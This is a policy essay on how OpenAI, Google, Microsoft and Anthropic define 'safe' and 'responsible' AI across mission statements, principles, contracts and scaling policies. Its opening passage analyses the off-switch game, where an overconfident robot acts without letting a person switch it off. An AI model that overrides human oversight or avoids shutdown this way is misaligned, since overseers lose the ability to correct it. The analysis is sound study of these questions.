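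Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person will switch the robot off if U is negative, which is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never lower than U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, but gains nothing if the robot is certain which it is.

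But people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. So the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it went ahead.

That condition can fail badly if the robot is overconfident. A robot 99% sure that its action is good will act at once, because it expects 9.8 from acting and only 9.4 from waiting for someone who errs 5% of the time. If the true odds are still 60 to 40, acting will bring 2 on average, although waiting would have brought 5.5. Ryan Carey made the general point in 2018 that when programmers give such a system mistaken starting beliefs, it may have no reason to let people shut it down.

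In this game, "beneficial" has a testable meaning, because an engineer who knows the robot's beliefs and the person's error rate can calculate whether the robot will defer. It is much harder to say what would count as success for a company that promises to benefit humanity. The company's actions help some people and harm others, but the game has only one person and no rule for adding up several people's gains and losses. The public also lacks the off switch that the person in the game has.

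### Nine tax returns, six wordings

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory, and American nonprofits must file a public return every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), on a form that has a space for a brief description of their mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, explains that the IRS can use this description to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* indexes the returns for 2016 to 2024. Willison extracted the descriptions from all nine returns and found six different wordings.

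| Tax years | Safe AI | Freedom from financial return | Wide and even distribution | Openness | Responsible deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes | Yes | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | No |
| 2018–19 | Same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2020 | Same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop" safe AI | Yes | Yes | No | "responsibly deploy" |
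| 2022–23 | Same, and AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes | No | Same |
| 2024 | No | No | Only "all of humanity" | No | No |

The 2020 change was small. OpenAI wrote "humanity" where it had written "humanity as a whole".

The clause about openness was the first that OpenAI removed from the mission description in its tax returns. OpenAI had stated it only as a wish, but outsiders could check it more easily than anything else in the description, because they could see whether OpenAI published its work. OpenAI gave a reason in its 2018 Charter, where it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, but it gave no explanation in the tax returns.

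Until 2021, OpenAI's mission was to help the world build safe AI, which it could have done by publishing research and advising others. In that year's revision, OpenAI said it intended to build and deploy the technology itself. It added the word "responsibly" along with the reference to deployment, but set no standard for what counted as responsible.

The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" lasted until 2023, though OpenAI's finances had changed a great deal by then. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, says that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Microsoft could receive profits of up to 100 times its initial investment. One could still defend the phrase, because the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and did not itself have to make money. That defence weakened in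 late 2024, when investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, and by then deleting the phrase made the description more accurate.

The deletion of "safely" attracted the most attention, and some of the reporting was wrong. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, a *Fortune* article, Gioino (2026) wrote that the word had appeared in every earlier return, but it appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, for example, OpenAI wrote "safe AI technology". *Fortune*'s list of the wordings is also unreliable, because it runs deleted and inserted words together. The sentence about openness seems to remain in that list until 2019, but it is missing from the 2019 description on Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofits' data. The number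 of changes in *Fortune*'s headline is also wrong, because six wordings make five changes, not six.

The correction makes the last revision look more drastic. "Safely" had been in the mission for only two years, but OpenAI had mentioned safe AI in all eight earlier returns. The return for 2023 still contained the long description. In the return for 2024, which Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, one sentence replaced it: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." (OpenAI has left out the apostrophe since 2016.)

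OpenAI had already used this sentence in the Charter, so for the tax years 2018 to 2023 it gave the public a shorter mission statement than it gave the IRS. OpenAI still discussed safety elsewhere in the 2024 return. Under its achievements for the year, it wrote about the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" and described its new Safety and Security Committee.

The nonprofit that files the mission statement is a tiny part of OpenAI, with one employee and about $7.8 million in expenses reported for 2024. But OpenAI stated in both tax returns that each of its related organisations is legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission. A shorter mission could therefore narrow what the whole group has to pursue, although a brief description on a tax form does not by itself change any organisation's legal purposes.

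Taken alone, the 2024 mission line rules out almost no conduct. "Ensure" sounds stricter than "help the world build", but the duty concerns AGI, which OpenAI does not define in the return, and it barely covers the products that OpenAI sells in the meantime. A careless release would have been hard to reconcile with the earlier wording, "responsibly deploy safe AI technology", but under the new sentence it would be much easier to explain as a mistake on the way to a beneficial AGI.

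### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made more definite promises in the Charter. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest and to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

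The reasoning behind OpenAI's promise to assist a value-aligned project that came close to AGI first is sound. If two laboratories are close together, each may skip a month of testing for fear that the other will use it to get ahead. A leader that expects its rival to join it can take the month to test. But the leader has to believe the promise, and the wording gave OpenAI several ways to avoid keeping it. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a project was value-aligned, or who would estimate its chance of success. The rival also had to be close to AGI before OpenAI was, so OpenAI could decline to help by judging that it was equally close. There was no penalty for breaking the promise.

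Even so, this was a real commitment, with an actor, an action, a condition and a rough numerical standard. Few safety names have come with a promise that would require a developer to give up so much. OpenAI would break it by continuing to compete after agreeing that a careful competitor was ahead and would probably build AGI within two years.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They include no promise to stop competing, and Altman did not mention the Charter. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared the two texts for Euronews and pointed out that the promise was missing. In a public policy agenda that June, OpenAI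 (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work.

The new principles have probably superseded the Charter in practice, although OpenAI never repealed it. This is odd because Altman also promised in the new document that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Charter was the obvious place to start being transparent, and OpenAI could have told readers in one sentence whether the old promise still held.

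The nearest equivalent to the 2018 promise comes under "resilience". Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the 2018 promise because it covers societal problems and does not require a rival to be in the lead. But it is also far weaker, because Altman only predicts such periods, without saying what would start one, and OpenAI's part in them depends on the cooperation of others.

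There is a reasonable case for retiring the old promise to stop competing. It suited a world in which one careful project might pull ahead of everyone else. With several large companies close together, OpenAI could step aside for one of them and leave the rest still racing. Altman did not discuss the promise. He acknowledged that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" and argued more generally that it must update its positions as it learns. As an example, he said the company had once worried about releasing its GPT-2 model, a worry he now considers misplaced.

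OpenAI has since written more warmly about competition. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, argues that from a commercial perspective competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018 OpenAI also worried about concentrated power, but it saw a competitive race as a danger. The 2026 statement still proposes restraint, but for the whole industry rather than OpenAI alone, through shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

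### How OpenAI writes about safety, policy and ethics

The tax returns and the Charter are a very small part of what OpenAI publishes. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles from the company's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025, and 180 research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and recorded how often each concept appeared each year. They also used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and read the texts that used "ethics" or a related form, including 30 of the publications.

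The counts below come from the website articles.

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 92 | 122 |
| Benefit humanity | 0 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

OpenAI wrote about safety on its website more in 2024 than in any earlier year, then left the word out of the mission statement in its tax return for that year. Anyone who judged the company by how often it mentioned safety would have concluded that safety was becoming more central.

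Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust these raw counts for the amount of text OpenAI published each year, so some of the growth in "safety" may reflect OpenAI publishing more. Volume cannot explain the differences between the rows, however. "Benefit humanity", the phrase at the centre of OpenAI's mission, has never been a large part of its public language. The company used safety words 8 times as often as the phrase in 2021 and 38 times as often in 2024.

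Word counts can mislead when a word changes meaning, as "policy" did. The word was common in 2017 because OpenAI did a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In that field, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. The word became rare, then returned in 2023 in phrases such as "usage policy" and "safety policy". The earlier and later mentions concern different subjects, so a graph of the totals would wrongly suggest that OpenAI lost interest in one subject and then regained it.

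"Safety" changed more gradually. Early articles use phrases about research, such as "concrete safety problem". Much of the 2019 peak seems to come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing whether systems learn without doing damage. Later phrases refer to procedures and organisations, such as "safety bounty", "safety incident", "safety security committee" and "safety testing". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that the word now signals compliance, governance and evaluation. This meaning is narrower in one way than a promise to make technology safe, because a company can complete every test and still release something dangerous, though outsiders can check whether a test took place.

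OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics" or related forms, which appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%). Eleven of those used it once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. By July 2025, OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the body. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

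Wilfley and colleagues' evidence does not quite support their claim of significant ethics washing, because they found that OpenAI mostly avoids ethical language. They also did not examine its conduct, which they recommend other researchers do. They did not compare OpenAI with other developers either, so it is hard to know whether 3.8% is unusual. They have better support for their claim that OpenAI now discusses almost everything in terms of safety and risk. An engineer can work on an "unsafe" model, but questions such as who should lose their job to it are harder to describe in those terms.

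### Ownership and control after the restructuring

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and twenty days before Altman signed the shortened mission. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose directors must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. Ebrahim points out that the directors decide how to weigh these interests and which benefits and harms to report. (Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had accused its leaders of betraying their shared vision for it, but a federal judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.)

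The Foundation received 26% of the new company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board, as Ebrahim also reports. Ebrahim and Gioino both confuse ownership with control. Ebrahim infers that the nonprofit board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, and Gioino writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control".

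The Foundation's stake entitles it to 26% of any money OpenAI Group distributes to shareholders. The Foundation also appoints all of the company's directors, regardless of how much stock it owns, so it chooses the people who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI board, could therefore accurately write in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" (Taylor, 2025).

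Ebrahim's criticism is stronger about independence than about formal control. When Ebrahim wrote in early 2026, all but one of the board members sat on both boards, so the people who should supervise the company were largely supervising themselves. Investors can also exert pressure without appointing anyone to the board. The terms of the 2024 funding, for example, helped bring about the restructuring.

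The stake matters for a different part of the old mission, the promise to distribute benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The cap on investors' profits was a way to carry out that promise, but the new shares have no cap. Under the old terms, an investor who put in $1 billion with returns capped at 100 times the investment could take out no more than $100 billion, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. If AGI turned out to be worth many trillions of dollars, most of the money would have gone to a charity.

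Taylor put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because it was giving up its claim on a very valuable future. OpenAI replied that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on the size of the warrant and on how much AGI proves to be worth.

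Ebrahim prefers arrangements that keep money and control together. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit institute. Neither had to raise nearly as much money as OpenAI wanted for computing power, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI could have copied them.

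### Whether "benefits" already includes "safely"

Under the new arrangement, a safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not financial issues, when they decide safety and security questions. Before the restructuring, OpenAI had announced that the company's governing documents would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". These provisions make the mission's wording much more important than it would be at an ordinary company.

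Directors of a nonprofit are accountable for upholding its mission. Ebrahim objects that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly refers to safety, so it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it.

Suppose the directors approve a model that will speed up medical research but has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon. Under the 2023 wording, they would have to answer a critic who asked whether this was "safe AI technology". Under the 2024 wording, they could reply that humanity will benefit on the whole. They would be guided by the mission, as the rules require, but could learn little from it about how much risk to accept.

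OpenAI maintains that nothing essential has changed. In a statement, the company said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits. It added, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." Gioino dates the statement to the announcement of the restructuring, before Ebrahim's article was published. Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission on its website.

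The reply is partly right. An AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, so the short mission rules out the worst results. OpenAI also adopted that sentence in 2018, in the same document in which it promised to stop competing with a safer rival. This counts against Ebrahim's further claim that the new wording signals that OpenAI puts profit ahead of safety.

But "benefits" and "safely benefits" are different standards, as the off-switch game shows. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, so a robot that acts without asking is beneficial in expectation, but it does harm four times in ten. A robot that waits does no harm as long as the person judges correctly. Acting without asking can therefore meet the standard of "benefits" but not that of "safely benefits". OpenAI could answer that "ensure" excludes such a gamble, and on a strict reading it does. However, Altman wrote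 in the 2026 principles that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", which makes the strict reading hard to rely on.

If OpenAI does read its mission strictly, it would lose nothing by restoring the word "safely", and its directors would again be accountable for meeting that standard.

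## Responsible AI at Google and Microsoft

In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI promised to "responsibly deploy" AI but gave no standard for what counted as responsible. By then, Google and Microsoft had been using the word for years and had attached rules to it. Google published a list of things it would not build, and Microsoft wrote procedures for its engineers.

### Where the word came from

The word "responsible" also has a history in research policy. In the early 2010s, European research funders began asking scientists for "responsible innovation". In a well-known 2013 framework, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten asked researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, question their own assumptions, involve the public and change course based on what they learned. The European Union built a similar idea into Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020.

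Responsibility in this sense could delay a project. A British team wanted to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high, as a first test of equipment for cooling the climate. The public body funding the work postponed the test and asked the team to consult the public more. The researchers cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a patent dispute.

Zhang and colleagues date the earliest literature on "responsible AI" to about 2017. They describe it as a response to the complaint that AI ethics had produced plenty of principles but no plan for acting on them. In industry, the term took on the simpler meaning of building and releasing AI within a legal, ethical and trustworthy framework. It is hard to show that companies took the term from research funders. Those funders could withhold money from a team that ignored the rules, whereas a company that calls its AI responsible is usually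 judging its own work.

Microsoft drafted its first AI principles in 2016. That year, it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives a commercial reason for the effort: "people do not use technology they do not trust". Google's more immediate reason was a revolt by its own staff.

### Google's seven objectives and four refusals

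Under Project Maven, Google supplied the US military with AI that analysed drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). TechSpot reports more than 4,600 signatures. Kelleher wrote that dozens of workers then resigned, while TechSpot counts at least 13. Google decided not to renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles on 7 June.

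In *AI at Google: our principles*, Pichai called the company's AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven of them were objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google should make it available for uses that fit the other six.

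Google also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy. One was technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google would proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three, which had no such exception, were weapons and anything else meant mainly to injure people or directly help someone injure them; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

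Google's refusals were narrower than some later accounts suggest. Pichai had written that Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, though Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) describes the refusals as a ban on military use. Google had also ruled out only surveillance that breaks international norms, whereas Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) says it had ruled out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance.

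Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time. Even so, the principles seem to have cost the company business. Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former researcher there, attributes this to the principles, although Google also lacked some of the government certifications it needed.

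### The 2025 revision, clause by clause

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its entire 2018 *AI Principles*. The new version has three principles: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". It no longer lists what Google refuses to do. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | Effect on what Google may do |
|---|---|---|---|
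| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Go ahead where benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks | None |
| Weapons | No AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people | No mention | It may build them if it judges the benefits large enough |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No mention | It may decide case by case |
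| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them | It may take on a doubtful project after reviewing it |
| People affected by AI | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms | It need not offer explanations or appeals |
| Privacy | Opportunity for notice and consent, control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" | It may choose its own methods, within the law |
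| Testing | Testing in constrained environments and later monitoring, "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" testing and monitoring | It has less room to skip them |
| Intellectual property | No mention | Respect for intellectual property rights | It has a new duty |

Under its 2018 principles, Google would have broken its word by agreeing to supply an army with software to pick targets for a missile, even if it believed the missile would deter an invasion. Under the 2025 principles, it may agree if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and an outsider could hardly show that either agreeing or refusing broke a promise.

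The clause on international law does not rule out most weapons, since most are legal. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a slight overstatement, because Google would still break the clause if it released a product without any due diligence. But a company can carry out due diligence, find a serious problem and release the product anyway.

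The revision is a narrowing, as this report uses the term, because "responsible" no longer covers a refusal to make weapons. Other parts of the revision broaden the meaning, and the wording on testing is firmer than before.

### Google's reasons and its critics

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced the new principles. In *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025), they argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology that would soon be as common as mobile phones, and that bodies such as the G7 had since published frameworks that any company could use. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies that share democratic values should help to support national security.

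Google wrote that it was "updating" its principles but did not mention that the update removed its commitments not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons. Bicheno (2025) noted the omission in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*. Bloomberg's reporters had to rely on screenshots of the old page, according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

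The argument about general-purpose technology is weak, because Google had already promised in 2018 to consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying a general tool or building a custom one. The new frameworks don't help much either, since they don't cover whether a company should make weapons.

The argument about democracies is better. If an authoritarian state might win a war because its opponents lacked good AI, refusing to help those opponents could lead to deaths. In an April 2025 TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis said people could no longer take for granted that democratic values would win. Turner accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that Google could still have set limits, for example by permitting missile defence and forbidding autonomous targeting without human control. That seems right. Hassabis gave a reason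 to amend the ban on weapons, but Google deleted the ban and put no other limit in its place.

Hassabis also told TIME that "nothing's changed about our principles", and told Axios that a project's benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm". That test does appear twice in the 2018 text. But Google also made three refusals in 2018 that applied regardless of expected benefit, and it has since removed them.

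Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) similarly criticizes "vague language", and campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly concluded that governments should pass binding rules. A case-by-case test can still stop a project. Turner credits Google with apparently withdrawing from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But such a test requires Google to know what its customer will do.

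### A contract for "any lawful government purpose"

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, as a Pentagon official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

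Google told Reuters that providing its commercial models on standard industry terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

The 2018 principles might not have ruled out this contract. A general-purpose model is not a weapon, and Google could have argued that the model's principal purpose was not to injure people. But classified networks are used for weapons targeting as well as less violent work, so Google would at least have needed to exclude targeting to be sure of keeping its promise. Under the 2025 principles, Google needs only to find that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Turner asks how Google can weigh them when it will not know which lawful purposes the military has in mind.

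According to TechSpot, Hassabis defended the company's position by saying it made sense to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. This is a poor defence of the revision, because Pichai had explicitly allowed military cybersecurity in 2018.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October over its military contracts, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Google replied that it has a consistent process for reviewing its public-sector contracts, which includes checking that they comply with its AI principles. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's reporting, includes this reply and the view of Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned earlier that month. Kirsch thought that Google knew little about how the Pentagon used its AI and had no apparent power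 to control that use.

Google's reply is probably accurate, but it would have been much more informative in 2018, when a reviewer had to ask whether a contract involved weapons.

### How Google uses "responsible" in 2026

The 2025 principles are still in force. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks company policies, had recorded no change to them on its *Google AI Principles* page by 21 October 2026.

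The language around the principles has shifted, though. Pichai wrote of standards that "govern" research, but Richardson and King (2026), both vice-presidents at Google, call the principles "north star standards that guide" it in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. They write that responsibility also means "enabling broad access" to AI so that people and society get the most benefit from it. Google is more direct on its public policy site, where it writes that people have come to associate responsibility with avoiding risks, but that the company sees improving people's lives as the other half.

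Google broadened the meaning of responsibility by putting wide access on the same level as preventing harm. It had not done this before, although social benefit was already the first of its 2018 objectives. If responsibility includes access, a company can describe either delaying or releasing a system as the responsible choice.

When Google describes a particular model, it uses "responsible" to refer to a series of checks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) presents Gemini 3 as a case of "responsible AI in action". Google's staff attacked the model to find weaknesses, tested it for severe risks under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, and gave early access to outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. A review forum at Google DeepMind approves each model's release, and monitoring continues afterwards. Google reports that Gemini 3 became less sycophantic and better at resisting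 hidden malicious instructions.

These checks are useful, and they give "responsible" a more definite meaning than the principles do. They mostly concern how a model behaves and whether someone might misuse it, so they cannot settle whether Google should sell a well-behaved model to an army.

### From a principle to a procedure at Microsoft

Microsoft formally adopted six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It still called them its "enduring North Star" in its 2025 report, and has since added a second safety name, "humanist", for its work on superintelligence. On their own, the principles rule out almost nothing, since nobody could prove, for example, that a company had broken "inclusiveness".

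Microsoft spells out its responsible AI principles in the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook it first wrote in 2019 and published in revised form in 2022. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard sets detailed targets and step-by-step instructions for each principle.

Under accountability, the Standard requires an impact assessment. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) explains that development of generative AI, which produces text or images, begins with this assessment. A team identifies what could go wrong, what harm would follow and how to prevent it. For example, a team building a tool to summarise patients' records might write that a summary could omit an allergy, that a doctor might then prescribe the wrong drug, and that the tool should link every summary to the full record.

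The team must then measure the risks it has identified, for instance by counting how often test summaries leave out an allergy, and check whether its safeguards reduce them. Experts elsewhere in the company review high-impact uses, which would probably include this one. After a limited release, the team monitors the tool and must have a way to withdraw it. In 2024 Microsoft introduced an internal system that gathers the Standard's requirements in one place.

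This procedure has most of the parts of a commitment. It specifies an actor, an action and a condition, and the team sets measurable standards for its own product. Microsoft decides what happens if a step is skipped. Everyone who oversees compliance works for the company or sits on its board: senior managers in each division, a council of executives that meets every quarter, and a board committee that receives regular reports.

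Microsoft reports that its pre-release review and testing covered every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024, and every release of its own Phi models. By early 2024 it had also published 33 "transparency notes", which tell customers about its AI services. Outsiders can read and judge the notes, but they can learn less from the claim about reviews, because Microsoft could have reported complete coverage even if it had approved every model unchanged. A more informative figure would be how often a review delayed, altered or stopped a release.

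### What a 99% training rate measures

Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 transparency reports both give a 99% completion rate for employee training that covered responsible AI. The 2024 figure is the share of employees who had completed the responsible AI module in the company's annual training on business conduct by the end of 2023. The 2025 figure is the share who had completed the company's general ethics course, which "included training on responsible AI", by 22 January 2025.

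The course is compulsory, so the figure mainly shows that Microsoft can get its staff to finish compulsory courses. It doesn't measure what they learned or whether any of them then built a product differently. It also counts every employee equally. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in 2024, so 1% is more than 2,000 people, and it matters a great deal whether they work on the next model or in an unrelated job such as catering.

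Attendance at voluntary training is a better measure of interest. Seven learning sessions on responsible AI in 2024 had 6,798 attendees in total, or about 970 each, though some people may have attended several. A larger event late that year drew 1,020 people to its live session, less than 0.5% of the workforce.

Microsoft's count of its responsible AI specialists, which rose from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023, is more useful, because staff cost money and a company that only wanted to look good could manage with fewer. But it still measures effort, as does Google's report that one of its teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find weaknesses in its models. Readers can't tell from that number whether the exercises found any weaknesses or kept finding the same one.

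Meyer and Rowan's theory is that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy and then decouple them from daily work. The theory predicts figures like these, but the figures do not show that decoupling has happened at either company, because an organisation that took its procedures seriously would also train its staff and count its exercises.

### Prohibitions and procedures

Outsiders could not enforce Google's refusals, but they could tell when Google was at risk of breaking one. A journalist with a copy of a contract for targeting software would have had enough evidence of a breach, and Google's employees could object to a planned deal by quoting the company's own words. To show that Microsoft had broken the procedures in its Standard, a journalist would need to know that a particular team had skipped its impact assessment, which only an insider is likely to know.

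Google's refusals, however, covered very few of its decisions, since hardly any of its engineers would ever have built a weapon. A procedure like Microsoft's applies to thousands of ordinary faults, such as the allergy missing from the summary. If Microsoft follows its Standard, it probably prevents more everyday harm than Google's list did.

The Standard gives no similar protection against a bad customer. 王 also reports that Microsoft signed a Pentagon contract like Google's in 2026, and none of its six principles prevented this. Microsoft drew less criticism for inconsistency than Google because it had no published refusal that it could abandon.

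Microsoft has also refused some uses of AI, after a legislature required it to. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, Microsoft searched its existing products for anything that might break the law and added the banned uses to its internal restrictions. It also explicitly banned social scoring in the code of conduct that its business customers must accept. Microsoft could delete that ban, as Google deleted its refusals, but social scoring would still be illegal in the EU.

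## Responsible scaling at Anthropic

Google used "responsible" for a list of things it would not build, and Microsoft used it for a review procedure. In September 2023, Anthropic used it for a promise to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind.

### An if-then promise

Scaling means making AI systems more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. A responsible scaling policy is an early kind of frontier safety framework. Under such a policy, if a model reaches a capability threshold before the matching safeguards are ready, the developer pauses training or delays the release until they are.

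The term "responsible scaling" came from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. Anthropic (2023) credited both in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from any developer.

Some people in AI safety disliked responsible scaling policies from the start. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies understated the risks and let companies oversell their commitments. The name "responsible scaling" is open to the same complaint, because it presupposes that a company can keep scaling responsibly, which the tests are supposed to determine. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies that month as "pauses done right".

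Anthropic borrowed the structure of its policy from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be of much use to a terrorist. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

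Anthropic had to test models often enough to catch a dangerous ability before it had fully developed. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, the tests should pick up warning signs from 1 unit. A model that narrowly passed at 0.9 units would next be tested at 3.6 units, where it should fail while still well short of 6.

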